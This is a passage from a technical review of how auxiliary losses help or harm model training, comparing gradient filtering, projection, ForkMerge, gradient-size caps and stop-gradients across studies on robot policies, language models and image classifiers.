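One remedy is to drop the auxiliary gradient whenever its cosine with the policy's gradient is negative. Another, called projection, removes only the part that opposes the policy's gradient, which here leaves (0, 0.8). With either remedy, a small step lowers the policy's loss by η, whatever the weight on the auxiliary loss.

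With larger steps, the curvature of the loss matters too. If the policy's loss has curvature L in every direction, a step along a vector d adds (L/2)η²|d|² to it. With Lη at 0.1, the projected step changes the policy's loss by

−η + 0.05η(1 + 0.64λ²)

which is positive once λ exceeds about 5.4. Late in training, the policy's gradient may have shrunk to (0.1, 0) while the auxiliary gradient is as large as ever. The limit on λ is then only about 0.54. An auxiliary loss can therefore do harm without any conflict, simply by moving the parameters too far.

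### The case for filtering

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed using the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine similarity with the main gradient is not negative. In their simplest example, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary loss helps. At θ = 5, reducing the auxiliary loss would move θ away from 10, so the method ignores the auxiliary gradient.

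They prove that training with a version of this filter converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. This doesn't guarantee that the auxiliary loss will help, or that training will be as fast as it would be without that loss. In one of their examples, the auxiliary gradient steers training into a flat region where the main loss falls very slowly. Because the proof assumes small steps, it also doesn't cover harm from curvature. And the cosine compares gradients at a single step, so an auxiliary gradient that opposes the policy's gradient now might still lead to a better policy later.

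Their grid-world experiment shows what the filter can do. Du and colleagues trained a teacher in mazes with rewards of 5 and 10, then removed the rewards of 10 and trained a student in the changed mazes. The auxiliary loss encouraged the student to copy the teacher, whose advice was now right in some places and wrong in others. After 10,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 mazes, the results were:

| Training | Average return |
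|---|---|
| Task reward only | Slightly above 1 |
| Copying the teacher only | 0 |
| Both, added together | 1 |
| Both, with the filter | 3 |

When the teacher had learned exactly the student's task, the filter did worse than plain addition because noisy gradient estimates sometimes made it reject helpful guidance from the teacher. The filter can also react late. When Du and colleagues trained an image classifier on unrelated pairs of categories, such as Komodo dragons and traffic lights, the filter began to block the harmful loss only after about 15,000 steps.

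Several papers from 2026 report frequent gradient conflict and recommend gradient projection. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* uses an auxiliary loss to guide a robot policy's attention, and projection activated 11,152 times in 20,000 training steps. *ACE-SQL* trains one language model both to select database columns and to write queries, and reports that adding the two losses together can make the model worse at both. *AcrossVAM2.0*, which trains a video generator, found conflict in 41%, 58% and 53% of the last 100 steps of its three runs.

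These frequencies are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem. In a network with millions of parameters, two unrelated gradients are almost perpendicular, and their cosine is negative by chance about half the time. The average cosines in *AcrossVAM2.0* were within 0.004 of zero. Strong agreement and strong conflict could have cancelled out, as the paper suggests, but nearly unrelated gradients could also produce this average. The robot study has better evidence of real conflict, because its cosines varied widely early in training and were often clearly negative before settling near zero.

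### ForkMerge's evidence against conflict

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the conflict explanation in *ForkMerge*. They updated partly trained image classifiers once on the task and auxiliary losses together, using various auxiliary weights, and measured how accuracy changed on held-out images. Gradient conflict was only weakly related to harm, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed.

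A conflicting gradient can make the training loss fall more slowly but improve accuracy on new images by preventing the network from memorizing its training data. Jiang and colleagues think earlier researchers missed this because they looked at how fast the training loss fell. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, often opposes the main gradient but is still useful.

They also distinguish harm that a better weight can prevent from harm that occurs at every weight. Adding training on other kinds of images made a classifier for paintings more accurate at a low weight and less accurate at a high one. It made a classifier for quick sketches (Quickdraw) less accurate at every weight they tried, which they attribute to the other images being too unlike the sketches.

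ForkMerge therefore ignores gradient directions. It trains two copies of the network for a while, one on the target task alone and one on the target and auxiliary tasks together. It then takes the weighted average of their parameters that scores best on held-out examples of the target task, and repeats the process from the merged network. If the auxiliary task only hurts, the joint copy gets no weight. EIPO similarly uses task return to set the weight on a novelty bonus.

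Jiang and colleagues compared methods on DomainNet, a collection of six kinds of image, taking each kind in turn as the target:

| Training | Average accuracy | Quickdraw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target task only | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| All tasks weighted equally | 63.0% | 50.8% |
| Cosine filter | 62.3% | 56.6% |
| Projection | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| ForkMerge | 71.1% | 73.0% |

Neither gradient method prevented the harm. But this evidence comes from image classifiers rather than agents, and ForkMerge needs held-out data that represents the target task well.

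Du and colleagues' results may differ because of the data. According to *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), gradient similarity predicts the benefit of joint training (r = 0.71) only if the tasks share training examples, with a sharp change at an overlap of about 30%. DomainNet's tasks use different images, whereas an agent usually computes both losses on the same experience. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues also found little benefit from the cosine filter on NYUv2, where three tasks use the same photographs. The filter improved performance over separate training by 0.09%, compared with 0.30% for equal weighting and 4.03% for ForkMerge.

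### Harm from unrelated gradients

Language models provide a clear case in which an auxiliary loss does harm even though its gradient has almost no measured alignment or conflict with the task gradient. Many models have an extra component that predicts several future tokens at once, and training it jointly with the model helps early in training. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*, studied what happens when developers keep this component's loss during reinforcement learning.

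The prediction loss, at a weight of 0.1, met the definition of dominance in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The model averaged 47.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 58.9% when the prediction loss could not change the main model. On the 2024 AIME competition, its accuracy was 16.1% instead of 45.3%.

The gradients of the prediction loss and the policy were nearly uncorrelated because advantages average zero. The prediction loss makes the tokens of every response more likely, whether the response is good or bad. The policy's gradient weights each response by its advantage, so the two gradients align on responses with positive advantages and oppose each other on those with negative advantages. These effects cancel on average if the size of a response's gradient doesn't depend on its advantage.

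Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the improvement from each training step. The auxiliary loss contributes

ηλ(1 − Lη)(g_policy · g_aux) − (Lη²λ²/2)|g_aux|²

to that limit, where both gradients point towards improvement. The left-hand term depends on direction and the right-hand one on size. When the gradients are unrelated, only the penalty for size remains.

This explanation fits the main result better than it fits their other tests. In one, they trained the extra component on the same kind of objective as the policy so that the gradients would agree at first. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 should have made the penalty 25 times larger, but the reported scores are identical at both weights on all six benchmarks. This suggests either a copying error or an effect that the formula doesn't capture. They didn't test the original prediction loss at a weight of 0.01, where the formula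 gives a penalty a hundred times smaller.

Their remedy sets λ at each step in proportion to (g_policy · g_aux) / |g_aux|², using estimates of both quantities that take little compute. The weight shrinks when the gradients become less aligned or when the auxiliary gradient is large. With this rule, the model averaged 61.7%, higher than the version in which the prediction loss couldn't change the main model. Most developers use the simpler method of blocking those changes during reinforcement learning, as in the recent models GLM-5 and Composer-2.

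Harm without conflict also appears outside reinforcement learning. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found that learning to predict electrical resistivity could make a network worse at predicting hardness, although the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002. The hardness predictions were much worse with 25,000 resistivity samples than with 5,000.

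Limiting the size of the auxiliary gradient addresses this more directly than filtering by direction. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) combines projection with a cap that keeps the auxiliary gradient no longer than the main one. In the two-parameter example, when the policy's gradient has shrunk to (0.1, 0), the cap shortens the auxiliary gradient from (0, 0.8) to (0, 0.1). The policy's loss then falls at every λ if Lη is below 1.

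### A robot that stopped following instructions

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much an auxiliary loss can damage a modern robot policy. The policy's backbone, a pretrained network of two billion parameters, processes camera images and a written instruction. A second network, the action expert, turns the backbone's output into movements.

The auxiliary task was to predict an affordance map, which marks where the gripper will next touch something. This seems ideal because a robot told to put the bowl on the stove has to know where the bowl is. An and colleagues generated the correct maps automatically by replaying demonstrations in a simulator that records every contact.

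They tested the policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups. Object varies the objects, Spatial varies their layout, Goal requires the robot to work out from the instruction which of several things to do, and Long combines several stages.

| Training | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No affordance task | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
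| Affordance loss changes the backbone | 100.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Stop-gradient, bridge starting at zero | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| Stop-gradient, bridge starting at random values | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

When the affordance loss could change the backbone, success fell by almost 29 points on Goal but rose slightly on Object and Long. The policy could still handle objects but had become much worse at following instructions.

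The remedy is a stop-gradient. The affordance head, which predicts the map, takes the backbone's internal state as input, but its loss updates only the head's parameters. The backbone continues to learn from the action loss. *GlucoPRISM* (2026), which trains a model on glucose measurements, found the same pattern. Training extra objectives jointly at full weight lowered the model's score from 65.85 to 60.57, but fitting them to a frozen network left it at 65.53.

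A stop-gradient on its own would also prevent the auxiliary task from helping, as it would in UNREAL, where all the benefit came through the shared layers. An and colleagues therefore added a bridge, which feeds what the head has computed into the action expert:

v′ = v + W r

Here v is the visual information the expert normally receives, r is an intermediate result from the head, and W is a matrix that training adjusts. Designers usually start such a matrix at zero so that the new connection can't disturb a pretrained model. But W stayed small after starting at zero, and setting r to zero after training made no meaningful difference. When W started at random values, the expert learned to use the head's output, and average success rose to 96.2%.

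An and colleagues didn't measure the angle between the gradients, so their study doesn't show that conflict caused the collapse. A stop-gradient removes the auxiliary update whatever its direction or size, so we can't infer from its success which of the two was responsible. The run without a stop-gradient also used an earlier configuration, and each result comes from a single training run.

Another possible explanation is that the affordance loss was not relevant enough to the main task. In the published design, the backbone processes the image before the instruction, so the head gets the instruction by a separate route. The affordance loss may therefore have mainly changed how the backbone processes images, and nothing in that loss would preserve the backbone's understanding of language.

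### Supervising only the hand

*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a robot that plans with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The network compresses each camera image into 192 numbers. The planner looks for actions whose predicted numbers are closest to those of a goal image.

In the stacking task, a trial succeeds if the hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position and the cubes within 4 cm of theirs. The compressed image was too imprecise for this because its typical error for the hand was about 3 cm. Hara and Suzuki therefore added a loss for predicting the positions of the hand, the cubes or both. They tested each model on the same 2,000 trials. In about half of these, the cubes were already in place, so the robot only had to move its hand.

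| Auxiliary loss | All trials | Only the hand must move | A cube must move too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| Hand position | −1.3 points | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cube positions | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Supervising each quantity helped in the trials that depended on it most and hurt in the others. For the hand, these effects nearly cancelled out, so the overall success rate barely changed. Supervising every quantity in the success criterion avoided the harm, and none of the models trained this way did significantly worse than the original on any task.

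Hara and Suzuki leave the mechanism unresolved. The network may have forgotten what it was not supervised on, since its typical error for the lower cube rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm with the hand loss. But such forgetting does not explain why the network did worse with the cube loss when only the hand had to move, because it located the hand more accurately than before.

The weight also mattered. Supervising the hand at a weight of 1 lowered overall success by 1.3 points, which is not a significant change, but at 0.03 it raised success by 5.3 points. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Among five models supervised on both quantities, with different weights and random seeds, the gains ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points. The pattern also varied by task. In the task of inserting a pod into a coffee machine, supervising the pod's position helped even in trials where only the hand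 had to move.

### Direction, weight or relevance?

Gradient direction is the weakest of the three predictors of harm. Filtering by direction helped determine when Du and colleagues' student should follow an outdated teacher, but it failed on DomainNet, and the language model lost 11 points even though the gradients were nearly unrelated.

An auxiliary loss's relevance seems to determine whether it can help at any weight, as the sketches on DomainNet suggest. If it can, its weight determines whether it does more good than harm, as with the robot hand. An irrelevant loss isn't necessarily harmful. In a task where a two-jointed arm had to reach set joint angles, Hara and Suzuki supervised the fingertip's position at a weight of 1, though the success criterion did not include it. Success fell by 1.25 points, which was not significant.

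λ is a poor measure of the auxiliary loss's weight, since a value of 0.1 ruined the language model while a value of 1 did no clear harm to the arm. A better measure is the length of the weighted auxiliary gradient relative to the policy's gradient. On current evidence, this ratio is the best single warning sign of harm, but few of these studies report it.

An experiment on An and colleagues' robot could separate the explanations. Researchers would let the auxiliary loss reach the backbone and compare the original training with three changes:

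- Remove the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the action gradient, then rescale the rest to its original length. If conflict causes the harm, success on Goal should recover.
- Keep the direction but limit the length to a tenth of the action gradient's. If size causes the harm, this should work and removing the conflict should not.
- Replace the affordance task with one that depends on language, such as naming the object in the instruction, and scale its gradient to the same length. If relevance matters most, Goal should suffer much less, even though the updates are just as large.

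They would need several training runs of each version, and runs with no auxiliary loss. They would also have to report the four groups of tasks separately, because an average can hide a gain in one ability and a loss in another.
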